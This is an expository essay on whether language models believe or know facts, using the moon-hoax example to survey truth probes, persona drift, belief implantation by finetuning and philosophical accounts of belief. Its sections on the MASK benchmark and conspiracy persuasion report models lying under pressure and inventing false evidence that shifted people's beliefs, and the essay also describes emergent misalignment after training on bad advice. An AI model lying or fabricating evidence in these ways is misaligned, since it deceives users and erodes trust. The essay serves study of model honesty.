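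The compliance test was the hardest for the earlier versions of the probe. On Llama, eight of the nine had an AUROC below 0.4, so they tended to rank an incorrect sum in the requested brackets above a correct sum in the wrong brackets. The ninth scored 0.956, but only because its scores were reversed on much of the other material. A probe like this would be no use for the moon hoax, because when the system prompt asks for a conspiracy theorist, calling the landing fake is the compliant answer, and the probe could score it as honest for that reason alone.

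Results on the other two tests were mixed. Three versions were almost perfect on the likelihood test, but one scored 0.399. The new probe scored 1.000 on all three tests in Llama, as expected, because its designers had chosen its training examples to remove these confusions. Its success with the 15 characters is better evidence, because none of them appeared in its training.

There are probably other confusions that nobody has identified. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three tests, but it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. Something other than likelihood, the character's belief, or compliance must have caused the low score.

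### Five answers as a "default belief"

To identify what the model holds when it isn't playing a character, Von Klinski and colleagues define its default belief as a position the helpful assistant states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. In practice, their evidence for a default belief is five matching answers under one system prompt.

This is another name for within-prompt consistency, which is weak evidence of how a model would answer if the question were worded differently. That hardly matters for the moon landing, which chatbots affirm in many settings, but it matters more for an obscure question, where a small change in wording might have produced a different "belief".

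The researchers also dropped the questions that the assistant got wrong, so the facts and the assistant's usual answer agree on every remaining question, and a probe that scores well could be tracking either. To separate them, a researcher would have to bring back questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong. If the probe's output matched the assistant's mistakes, it would be tracking something about the model's own position. If it matched the facts instead, the model would have stored a correct answer that even its default character does not give.

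The definition also gives the word "lie" an unusual meaning. Von Klinski and colleagues count any answer that contradicts the default belief as a lie, even when the user has asked for a conspiracy theorist and knows the model is playing one. They chose this definition because a false claim can harm readers whatever led the model to make it. This is reasonable for a safety tool, but a high score on their test doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

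### When a long conversation changes the character

In these experiments, a one- or two-line prompt set the character and the model answered once. Models can also leave the assistant character gradually, without anyone asking. Researchers call this persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an early example in which Meta's Llama 2 70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds.

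*The Assistant Axis* measured how far three open models drift from their assistant character during conversations. The researchers averaged each model's activations when it spoke as the assistant, subtracted its average activations when it played hundreds of other roles, and used the difference as a direction. A reply's position along this direction shows how closely the model resembles its usual assistant. Other AI models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with a hundred conversations for each kind of topic.

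The models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model that has drifted might therefore return most of the way to the assistant when the user asks for something practical.

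A conversation about camera exposures and radiation belts resembles the technical questions that kept models from drifting. But a user who believes in the moon hoax may instead insist that the model is only repeating what its developer allows. That is closer to the messages that caused drift, one of which accused the model of "still hedging" and of performing a routine about its training. The researchers looked at harmful and bizarre behavior and did not test whether drifting models got more facts wrong.

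Lampinen and colleagues did test facts, and their results are hard to reconcile with those of von Klinski and colleagues. In Lampinen and colleagues' chakra conversation, Gemma 3 27B's answers and the probe's readings reversed together, so by that measure there was no dissociation. Yet von Klinski and colleagues found a clear dissociation in the same model, using a probe trained with a similar safeguard, deliberately reversed answers.

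The length of the conversation could explain the difference. A long exchange gives the model many examples of the character's claims, while the prompt "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" gives it none. The two teams also read activations at different places, one at the word "Yes" or "No" and the other at the marker that closes the answer. The obvious next test is to try the new probe on long conversations, and von Klinski and colleagues recommend studying probes in conversations where the model drifts by itself.

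Other results favor the view that the model in the chakra conversation had taken on a role and still had the facts. Adding an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims moved the readings partly back, which would be hard to explain if the conversation had erased the information. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little, so the effect may arise because larger models are better able to adapt to what they have just read. A conversation about consciousness gave similar results when Gemma wrote its own side of the exchange.

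### Training a model into a character

Further training changes a model's parameters, which a prompt or a conversation does not, so it could change the facts stored there. Sturgeon and colleagues compared several kinds of training to see whether a model that learns to assert falsehoods also comes to represent them as true.

Researchers chose 15 historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and collected false statements that each would have believed. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that an invisible ether carries light. For each figure, they trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers written in that figure's voice. When asked who they were, the copies presented themselves as the figure in 98.4% of their answers.

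The researchers then used truth probes to see whether the old falsehoods had moved towards the truth. Because training can change the range of a probe's scores, they put the scores on a common scale:

$$z = \frac{s - \mu_{\text{false}}}{\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}}.$$

Here $s$ is the probe's score for a statement, and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ and $\mu_{\text{true}}$ are its average scores for ordinary false and true statements in the same model. A value of 0 means the statement scores the same as the average false statement, and 1 means it scores the same as the average true one. If training raises the value by 0.05, the statement has moved a twentieth of the way from the false average to the true average.

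Two further tests measured behavior. In the first, the researchers wrote a false claim into the conversation as though the model had made it, then had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the first one stood by the claim. In the second, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on whether the claim was true.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
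|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in a character's voice | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Training on a character's answers had little effect on the probe scores, and the models usually withdrew the character's false claims when the user objected. They often did so while still speaking as the character, so a model trained as Darwin could concede the point about the ether and keep answering as Darwin. When the claim was true and accepted by people of the period, the models defended it 64.9% of the time.

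In Open Character Training, the developer writes a short description of a character's voice and worldview, trains the model to prefer answers that fit it over the model's usual answers, and then trains the model on the character's reflections about itself. The resulting models defended the old falsehoods far more often. Their rate of denying modern facts that the character would have rejected was also 37.5 percentage points higher than the original model's. Their probe scores rose modestly but consistently.

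The last row of the table concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. A copy of Llama trained on bad medical advice gave harmful or hostile answers to 6% of unrelated open-ended questions, while the original gave none. The copy's probe scores rose most for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible, and the 0.28 in the table is the average for these two groups of statements.

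The researchers also tested a group of conspiracy claims, including the claim that a Hollywood studio staged the moon landing. In Llama, the scores of the false claims in this group rose by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.01 for plain falsehoods such as Paris being the capital of Germany. In two Alibaba models, the rises were 0.18 and 0.02. Training on bad medical advice can therefore move a model's internal score for conspiracy claims towards "true", even though the advice has nothing to do with the Moon. But a rise of 0.16 is less than a sixth of the distance to the score of an average true statement, and the researchers do not give a separate figure for the moon hoax.

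The rows of the table are not fully comparable. The 0.124 for Open Character Training was measured at an earlier layer than the 0.28, and it is a rise relative to similar falsehoods that the character would have rejected. At the same layer as the 0.28, this relative rise is 0.201, compared with −0.029 for training on a character's answers. The order of the three methods stays the same, but the gap between the last two shrinks.

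A more serious problem is that the 56% covers all 13 groups of statements the researchers tried on the model, including plain facts about geography, and the model defended false claims at high rates even in groups where its probe scores had barely moved. It had apparently become more likely to defend anything it seemed to have said, so its defense of a particular claim is poor evidence that it had come to represent that claim as true. In the models trained on a character's answers, by contrast, a claim's probe score helped predict whether the model would defend it. The rate rose from about 7% for claims with fairly low scores to 27% for those with fairly high ones.

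New training can also rotate the direction that separates true from false, so the researchers trained a fresh probe for each retrained model. To check that the result for emergent misalignment did not depend on this, they also used the original model's probe, and the rise for statements denying atrocities was larger, at 0.48 instead of 0.29. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may still be detecting plausibility or coherence rather than truth. Von Klinski and colleagues add that the probed statements appeared in the user's message, so it is unclear whether the model would have made them itself.

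If a model is trained to talk like a believer in the moon hoax, the training method could thus matter as much as how convincing the model sounds. Training on a few hundred answers in a believer's voice might barely change what the model has learned about Apollo, while training that reshapes its whole character might change it more. A user who only read the model's answers could not easily tell which had happened.

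### False statements under pressure

A model may assert something false because its instructions give it a reason to, even when it isn't playing an unusual character. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using 1,500 situations in which a truthful answer conflicts with another goal. For example, a company might want a flattering statistic, or a user might ask for a press statement that denies a known fact. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of situation, including some that ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods and others that test whether it repeats a falsehood it has already told.

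The benchmark compares a model's response under pressure with its later answers, in separate conversations, to neutral questions about the same fact. It asks three times directly and, if the answer is yes or no, twice through related details. If these answers agree, Ren and colleagues treat them as the model's belief. If they don't, the model has "no belief" and can't count as lying about that fact. A lie is a statement under pressure that contradicts the belief, whether or not the belief is correct.

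Let $B$ be the model's neutral answer, $S$ its statement under pressure and $T$ the truth. The benchmark scores accuracy by comparing $B$ with $T$ and honesty by comparing $S$ with $B$. A model is inaccurate but honest if it wrongly places the Apollo 12 landing in the Sea of Tranquility when asked neutrally and repeats this in a press release. If it gives the correct location, the Ocean of Storms, when asked neutrally but writes "Sea of Tranquility" because a client wants it, it is accurate but dishonest.

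By this measure, the models of early 2025 often lied. Grok 2 did so in 63% of the situations, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model in the main comparison was clearly honest more than 46% of the time, since many evaded the question when they did not lie. These models are now well out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Storing more facts did not make the models more likely to state them under pressure. Testing whether a model has the right information about Apollo therefore doesn't show whether it will give that information to someone who wants a different answer.

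This method checks beliefs more thoroughly than five runs of one prompt, because it includes indirect questions. Its weakness is that it takes the two measurements in different conversations, so the pressure might have changed the model's estimate of the facts instead of making it contradict that estimate. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out prompts that claim to present new evidence. They also left out silly requests, such as to say that the Moon is made of cheese, since nobody would be deceived.

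The researchers checked their labels by asking GPT-4o, later in the same conversation, whether its previous statement was true, using a prompt intended to free it from its role. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. So the model could usually identify its own false statement soon after making it, with the pressure prompt still in its context. But it might have recognised the falsehood only on rereading the statement, so the check doesn't show what information was active while it wrote.

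### Arguing for a conspiracy on request

The request can also be explicit. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for or against conspiracy theories and measured how people's beliefs changed. Each of 3,996 Americans named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the model a side. The moon hoax was one of 18 common topics. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories false.

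In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The third experiment instead told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the results when the models were told to argue for the theory. Belief is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last column is the share of checkable claims supporting the model's assigned side that the fact-check rated false.

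| Model | Change in belief | Argued for the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | 97% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-4o's safeguards made almost no difference to its willingness to promote a conspiracy theory, but instructing it to be accurate reduced its effect on belief by roughly two-thirds. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which it failed to argue for the theory. It often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

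The drop in false claims is the best evidence here about what information the model had stored. When the model was instructed to be accurate, the share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, even though the instruction contained no facts about any theory. The model made about as many checkable claims per conversation as before (12.0 compared with 12.6), so it did not achieve this by becoming vague. It must have had information that distinguished many true claims from false ones, but it had not used that information to exclude the false ones without the instruction.

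This comparison between conversations still can't show whether GPT-4o registered a particular invention as false while writing it. The researchers also withdrew the permission to invent evidence and demanded accuracy at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

Accurate claims did not always lead to an accurate conclusion. When GPT-4o argued for a theory under the accuracy rule, its arguments had 64% of the effect they had without the rule. Costello and colleagues attribute this to the model selecting and arranging true statements to mislead. For example, it could dwell on the telemetry tapes that NASA erased and leave out the surviving recordings to argue that the moon landings were faked.

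GPT-5.2 behaved differently from the other three newer models. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, so people came away believing the theory less. The other three probably knew the relevant facts too. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, lowered belief by 17.1 points when instructed to argue against the theories. The models seem to have differed mainly in what their training allowed them to say on request.

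GPT-5.2's resistance therefore doesn't show that it had better information about the theories, since a model that rejects every conspiracy theory would have resisted too. Asking it to argue for a true theory, such as the CIA's borrowing of a Soviet spacecraft, would help to rule out such blanket rejection, but the fact-check rated only 2% of the participants' theories true.

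## Whether the model believes the claim is false

A probe could distinguish the true answer from the false one even when Llama 3.3 70B was playing a conspiracy theorist who called the Moon landing staged. Whether the model therefore believed that people landed on the Moon depends on what a belief is, which philosophers disagree about.

### Three accounts of belief

On one account, believing something means having an internal representation of it that plays the right role. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of this view, described these representations as sentences in a language of thought. Storing the sentence isn't enough, since people also store sentences from novels without believing them. A belief has to combine with other beliefs to produce new ones, and with desires to produce actions. Someone who wants to see a piece of the Moon and believes that a certain museum owns one will go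 to that museum.

If this is right, what the model believes depends on which representation guides its reasoning. What it says in character matters little, because people often say things they don't believe. The probe found a good candidate for that representation in Llama, but it can't show that the representation guided anything.

Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a belief is a set of dispositions, whatever produces them. Someone who believes that people have walked on the Moon tends to say so when asked, to feel surprise when a friend seriously denies it, and to conclude that there are footprints there. Few people match such a profile completely. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet feels more surprise when a black student makes a clever remark than when a white student does. He thinks it is wrong to insist on a yes or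 no about whether she believes in equality, because once we have described her dispositions, there is nothing further to find out.

Playing a conspiracy theorist doesn't by itself put a model in this position. An actor who plays one on stage is still disposed to give the right answer after the show. If the model also returns to the facts when the role ends, and uses them in its work, it has most of the outward dispositions of someone who believes the claim is false. It may lack the inward ones, such as surprise, in which case it would match at most part of the human profile.

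Daniel Dennett holds that a system believes whatever we need to attribute to it to predict its behavior as that of a rational agent. He compares beliefs to patterns, which are real because someone who misses them has to do far more work to make the same predictions. A person who assumes that the assistant believes the Moon landings happened can predict what it will say about Moon rocks, footprints and reflectors.

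A system playing the conspiracy theorist might believe the moon landings were a hoax, or it might believe they happened and be acting. Both explanations predict the same lines during the scene, but they predict different behavior if the user interrupts to say that a child has an exam tomorrow and needs the right date.

On Dennett's account, consistent answers to one prompt are also weak evidence that the model believes the claim is false. Anyone who has seen the model answer "no" to a question a hundred times can predict the next "no" without attributing any belief to the model. Attributing a belief becomes useful only when it helps predict answers to other questions.

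The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein treat a language model's representations and its dispositions to act as separate topics, and concentrate on representations. They reply to several sceptical arguments about the psychology of language models, including the argument that a system trained only on text cannot understand prompts about the outside world. The Moon landings are a poor example for this argument, since almost everyone who believes in them learned about them from words and pictures.

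### Four requirements for a belief inside a model

Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that early probes failed on negated statements, have also proposed four standards for what researchers should call a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use (*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024). They acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation, so the standards fit Fodor's view better than Schwitzgebel's or Dennett's.

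A representation is accurate if it is mostly right where there is reason to expect the model to be right. In the moon-hoax case, the new probe that von Klinski and colleagues used on Llama made no mistakes in ranking the answers to the conspiracy theorist's questions. But a representation of what most people say would have been just as accurate, which is one reason Herrmann and Levinstein don't think accuracy is enough.

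Coherence means that the model's verdicts fit together as logic and probability require. If statement $A$ implies statement $B$, then

$$P(A) \le P(B) \quad\text{and}\quad P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1.$$

If a probe gives a probability of 0.97 to the statement that six Apollo crews landed on the Moon, it should give at least 0.97 to the statement that at least one crew did, and at most 0.03 to the statement that none did. The evidence that probes are coherent in this way is weaker, since they have often gone wrong on negations and on statements that combine several facts. Coherence would also not be enough to show that the model believes the claim is false. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures inside a model to be roughly coherent, even over a wide range of sentences. For instance, a representation of what a NASA press officer would say could be perfectly coherent.

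A model meets the uniformity requirement if it represents truth in the same way whatever the subject. Without uniformity, a probe trained on claims about cities would reveal nothing about how the model represents claims about the Moon. Uniformity comes in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect actual models to fall in the middle. The results so far fit that expectation. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on simple facts also worked on conspiracy claims but did worse on claims about fictional characters, and a long conversation could reverse another probe's readings on one topic.

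The last requirement, use, has the least support in the moon-hoax case. Marks and Tegmark showed that a truth direction affected how a model labelled simple statements, but they did not show that a model relies on its representation of the landings when it answers related questions.

### Whose belief it would be

All of this assumes that something in the model can hold a belief. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that. It distinguishes the simulator, which is the language model together with the software that samples its words, from the characters the simulator produces, which it calls simulacra. A character comes into being only when the simulator runs. The simulator can produce a huge range of characters, but it doesn't act on its own behalf and has no views.

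"Role play with large language models" says of a dialogue agent that "it is role-play all the way down." On this view, the helpful assistant is one more character, speaking its part when it calls the moon landing real, just as the conspiracy theorist is when he calls it staged. If that is right, it makes no sense to ask what the model believes behind its characters.

Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions in which a model says it has thought of an object but has not chosen one. If the player asks for the final answer again, the model may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. When asked about the moon hoax, however, the assistant says that the landing was real every time the tester regenerates the reply, so something fixed before the conversation began must determine the answer. Repeating the prompt does not show whether this is a belief or a habit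 of rejecting hoaxes.

One reply to the objection is to attribute the belief to the default assistant character. Post-training makes this character far more stable than the others, and it is the one people rely on when they ask a chatbot about history. This works well as long as the model stays in character, but models can drift out of it in long conversations, and nothing marks exactly when that happens.

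*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (Chalmers, 2025) describes the systems we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs, a weaker notion than belief. A system has a quasi-belief if its behavior can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, whether or not it has the belief. Chalmers also argues that the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. The assistant in one window can then quasi-believe that people landed on the Moon while the conspiracy theorist in another quasi-believes that they didn't. The two can disagree, as two people can, without either contradicting itself.

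The drawback of quasi-beliefs is that they are easy to attribute. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned users' remarks into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about those users. The post expresses the intuition that ELIZA and a language model differ in kind, and predicts that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model's quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

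Some of the difference can be measured. If we interpret ELIZA as curious, we can predict little beyond its next question. If a model has the quasi-belief that people walked on the Moon, we should be able to use that to predict how it writes code, makes estimates and responds to an argument. Researchers have tried to measure how far a claim influences such behavior, which they call belief depth.

### Giving a model a false belief

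Testing how deeply a model holds an existing belief is hard because nobody knows which parts of its training produced which answers. *Believe It or Not* avoids this problem by inserting new false claims into a model and then examining how the model treats them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues used 24 claims at four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
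| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| False event before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| Event after the data ends | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 |

One egregious claim closely resembles the moon hoax. The claim is that Western intelligence services made up the Berlin Wall in 1961, and that somebody built a physical wall only in late 1989, after staged celebrations, to support the lie.

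For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, then tried to implant the claim in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the one that worked best. For direct editing, they changed particular parameters so that, for example, a phrase about the best temperature for baking a cake led to 450°F instead of 350°F. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model further on 40,000 generated documents (about 20 million tokens) per claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The generated documents, which included news articles, textbooks and academic papers, were written as if the claim were true.

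They defined belief depth by three properties. A deeply held claim is general, meaning the model uses it in related tasks. It is robust, meaning it survives scrutiny and argument. And the model represents it internally the same way as its other knowledge.

To test generality, the researchers asked questions that depended on the claim without stating it. A model that believed cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature in code for a smart oven, allow for it when discussing safety in a commercial kitchen, and budget for ovens that wear out sooner. Prompting and synthetic documents produced this behavior, although less often for egregious claims in practical tasks such as writing code. Direct editing, which changes one association at a time, largely failed. A story about Kansas politics or Roman engineering doesn't break down easily into separate associations.

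In a comparison especially relevant to the moon-hoax question, the researchers kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied how many kinds there were, from paraphrases of a single description to a wide mixture. This made little difference to how often the model asserted the claim when asked directly, but the models trained on varied documents did much better on the indirect questions. Two models can therefore give the same answers to direct questions even though one has connected the claim to far more of its other knowledge.

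The models also asserted the implanted claims about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, even though all the generated documents were in English. This is some evidence that what a model has learned about Apollo in English would also affect its answers in other languages.

### Holding on to a claim under pressure

In the robustness tests, a false claim learned from training documents persisted where one given in a prompt did not. In reality, 59% of Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment. A model trained on documents containing the false version answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%. The researchers then told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, but it still answered that the amendment had passed. Under the same instruction, a model that had received the false version in its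 system prompt returned to the correct answer.

In another test, a second model argued against the claim over four rounds. The models trained on documents usually kept defending the claim and sometimes tried to persuade the second model of it. When challenged about Kansas, one attributed the result to high turnout in rural counties, a detail from the invented story. Longer reasoning also made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, reversed its position partway through its written reasoning at most 10% of the time, even though its prompt included an instruction to look for contradictions.

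Showing the model a source had a much larger effect than arguing with it. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, the trained models often gave up the false claim. But an unedited model often accepted a false account shown in the same way, even though it knew the true facts. A source can therefore override ordinary knowledge too. If a chatbot calls the moon landing fake after reading a convincing web page about the hoax, that is poor evidence that it never believed in the landing.

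The researchers also tried to distinguish believing from pretending. They told an unedited model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on ordinary questions, but its answers changed when acting on the claim would have caused real harm. The models trained on documents were much more likely to stick to the claim in those situations when it was subtle or described a false event from before the end of the training data. Dennett's two patterns, the believer and the actor, lead to different predictions in such cases.

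A further experiment bears on the role-play objection. The researchers labelled every training document as a fake inserted to make a model believe something false. The labels weakened the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. They then trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt called the claims false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed that prompt, the model stopped asserting the claims.

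Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed the role the model was playing but not its usual truthful character. If the assistant were just one role among many, it would be surprising for what the model learned while pretending to have so little effect on what it says by default. The result supports assigning beliefs to the default assistant, at least in this model. Sturgeon and colleagues similarly found that training on a historical figure's answers barely changed what a probe detected.

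### What the probes added

For the third property, the researchers trained a truth probe on 200 general statements and applied it to the implanted claims. The probe usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims, whether the claim came from documents or from a prompt. Yet the models given claims in a prompt had readily abandoned them under scrutiny. A probe can evidently classify a claim as true while the prompt supports it, even if the model doesn't hold the claim in any lasting way.

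In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any single direction could separate implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 topics they had left alone, and trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics before testing it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false claims the model had learned from documents. They missed all five about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

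The researchers then looked at which features of the model's activations such a probe relied on. One feature responds to conspiracy theories, including the claims that September 11 was an inside job and that nuclear bombs don't exist. The more a claim activated this feature, the more likely the probe was to classify it as false. Slocum and colleagues note that some of the implanted claims, such as the one about the Berlin Wall, resemble conspiracy theories. The probe may therefore have separated implanted falsehoods from knowledge partly because some of the falsehoods resembled conspiracy theories. A probe that classified the moon-hoax claim as false could be relying on the same feature, and its result would then be weak evidence of what the model has stored about Apollo.

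Other features responded to hypothetical scenarios and to words for what is normal. The generated documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probes may have detected traces of the training material. Even if a probe can distinguish an implanted claim from other knowledge, that doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim.

### The model that used a law it called false

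Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. A model trained on documents about a false law, in which gravity weakens with the cube of the distance, used that law to solve physics problems. The false law also affected the model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed the model a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text, the model correctly identified the law as false.

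The model doesn't seem to have known the truth all along and merely gone along with the documents. Nobody had asked it to, and it applied the law from the documents in places where a model that was only repeating them would have had no reason to mention it. The request for a critique implied that there was a mistake, but this hint can't be the whole explanation, because the same request didn't lead the model to find the mistake in most of the more plausible claims. The model must also have kept enough of what it had learned about the inverse-square law to recognise the mistake.

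Most likely, the model had two conflicting pieces of information, and the task determined which one it used. On Fodor's account, it might hold two contradictory beliefs, as people sometimes do, or one belief and one piece of unused information. Schwitzgebel's account would handle the case more easily, since it closely resembles his example of the professor. The model is disposed both to calculate with the false law and to criticize it, and there may be no further fact about whether it believes the law. On Dennett's account, neither attributing belief in the law to the model nor attributing disbelief would predict all its behavior.

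The moon-hoax case could have the same structure in reverse. A model might reject the hoax whenever someone asks about it, because post-training included many such questions, and still rely on parts of the hoax story when answering other questions. It might tell someone planning a lunar mission that no crew could survive the radiation belts. Asking "Did NASA fake the Moon landings?" would not reveal this, because the question resembles the request for a critique, which the gravity model also answered correctly.

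### Going along with a claim and accepting it

A prompt can make a model repeat a false claim, but the model may only be following the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a model to accept any claim they placed between special markers in its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false claims, and put each document's claim between the markers before the document. They then tested the model on claims that had not appeared in training.

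The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true without ever mentioning the prompt as the source, even in the model's written reasoning. An answer that begins "According to the facts provided" counts as a failure. On simple questions, the original model's belief rate was 0.09. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and to 0.86 after training on 10,000. When the prompt stated that Bill Gates had founded Apple in 1995, the trained model "remembered" this, used 2023 as the current year, and gave the company's age as 28.

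The trained model's behavior alone can't show that it accepts the claims, since the model may have learned only to stop naming its source. Sutradhar and Roger therefore used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the model into the words they point towards. At each layer, they counted how many of the top ten words were ones like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count just after the model had read the claim.

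| Model | Claim in the prompt | Average count |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on many claims | True | 0.010 |
| Trained on many claims | False | 0.013 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | A different false claim | 0.324 |

The original model could go along with a false claim, usually while naming the prompt as its source, but its activations still pointed towards words for falsehood, unlike the trained model's. The last two rows make this result more convincing, because a model trained on one falsehood lost the signal for that claim but kept most of it for others. The signal also matched how the models responded when a user objected twice. The original model still held the false claim in 0.6% of these conversations, and the trained model in 47%.

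There is some reason for caution, because training also reduced the count for false statements outside the special markers, from 1.74 words to about a third of a word. Training had therefore weakened the model's response to falsehoods in its system prompt. The trained model was also no more likely to drop claims with higher counts when the user objected. The count was better at distinguishing between models than between firmly and weakly held claims.

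Model size may matter too. After training on 1,000 or more of the claims, the larger Qwen3.6-27B treated them as true about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt, so most of its apparent belief was following instructions. Adding a reward for never mentioning the prompt raised the smaller model's belief rate, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this could have taught it to hide the source without changing how much it believed the claims.

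The distinction also applies to true claims. A chatbot that writes "NASA and other official sources state that the landings took place" may be reporting a position that it has learned to report. If it also relies on the landings having happened when no one has mentioned official sources, that is better evidence that it accepts that they did.

### Testing belief in the landings

The same tests would work for checking whether an ordinary chatbot believes that people landed on the Moon. The table adapts the methods of *Believe It or Not*.

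| Test | Sample question or set-up | What a believer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Did NASA fake the Moon landings? | Say no |
| Practical task | Write a program for a museum screen that shows how long ago someone first stood on another world. | Count from July 1969 |
| Implication | Why are the ages of craters more certain on the Moon than on Mars? | Mention rocks that astronauts collected |
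| Rough estimate | How many footprints are there on the Moon? | Work it out from twelve people and about 80 hours of moonwalks |
| Scrutiny | You were recently trained on something false. Using common sense, has anyone walked on the Moon? | Still say yes |
| Critique | A model with some false beliefs wrote this account of Apollo 11. What is false in it? (The account is accurate.) | Find nothing wrong with the landing |
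| Debate | A second model argues for the hoax over four rounds. | Keep to its position and answer the arguments |
| Representation | A probe trained on other topics reads "Astronauts walked on the Moon in 1969". | Represent it like other true statements |

A hundred runs of one prompt cover only the first row, in one wording. They don't test generality, robustness or representation. On Schwitzgebel's and Dennett's accounts, the next six rows would provide most of the evidence for a belief. Someone who agrees with Fodor would also want the evidence in the last row, and proof that the model uses what the probe detects.

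Today's leading models would probably pass most of these tests. But Apollo is so well documented that a model might recite even the answer about craters, so a tester should prefer questions that nobody is likely to have asked before. Asking matching questions about an undisputed event, such as the first ascent of Everest, would also help. If the model makes as many mistakes about Everest as about Apollo, they are more likely to come from poor arithmetic or weak reasoning than from doubt about the landings.

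Researchers with access to a model's parameters could also try to change the belief by training copies of the model on documents that describe the landings as staged. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models typically adopted a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more. The number of documents needed to make the model treat the landings as staged in its direct answers, estimates and code would roughly measure how firmly it had believed they were real.

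## Whether the model knows the claim is false

In a loose sense, anyone who believes something true knows it. A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria only wants to count the right answers. The Moon landings took place, so if a chatbot believes that they did, it knows this in the loose sense.

Philosophers usually hold that knowledge requires more than true belief. Someone who becomes convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails, and turns out to be right, has only made a lucky guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives this as the standard reason for adding a further condition, though philosophers disagree about what that condition should be.

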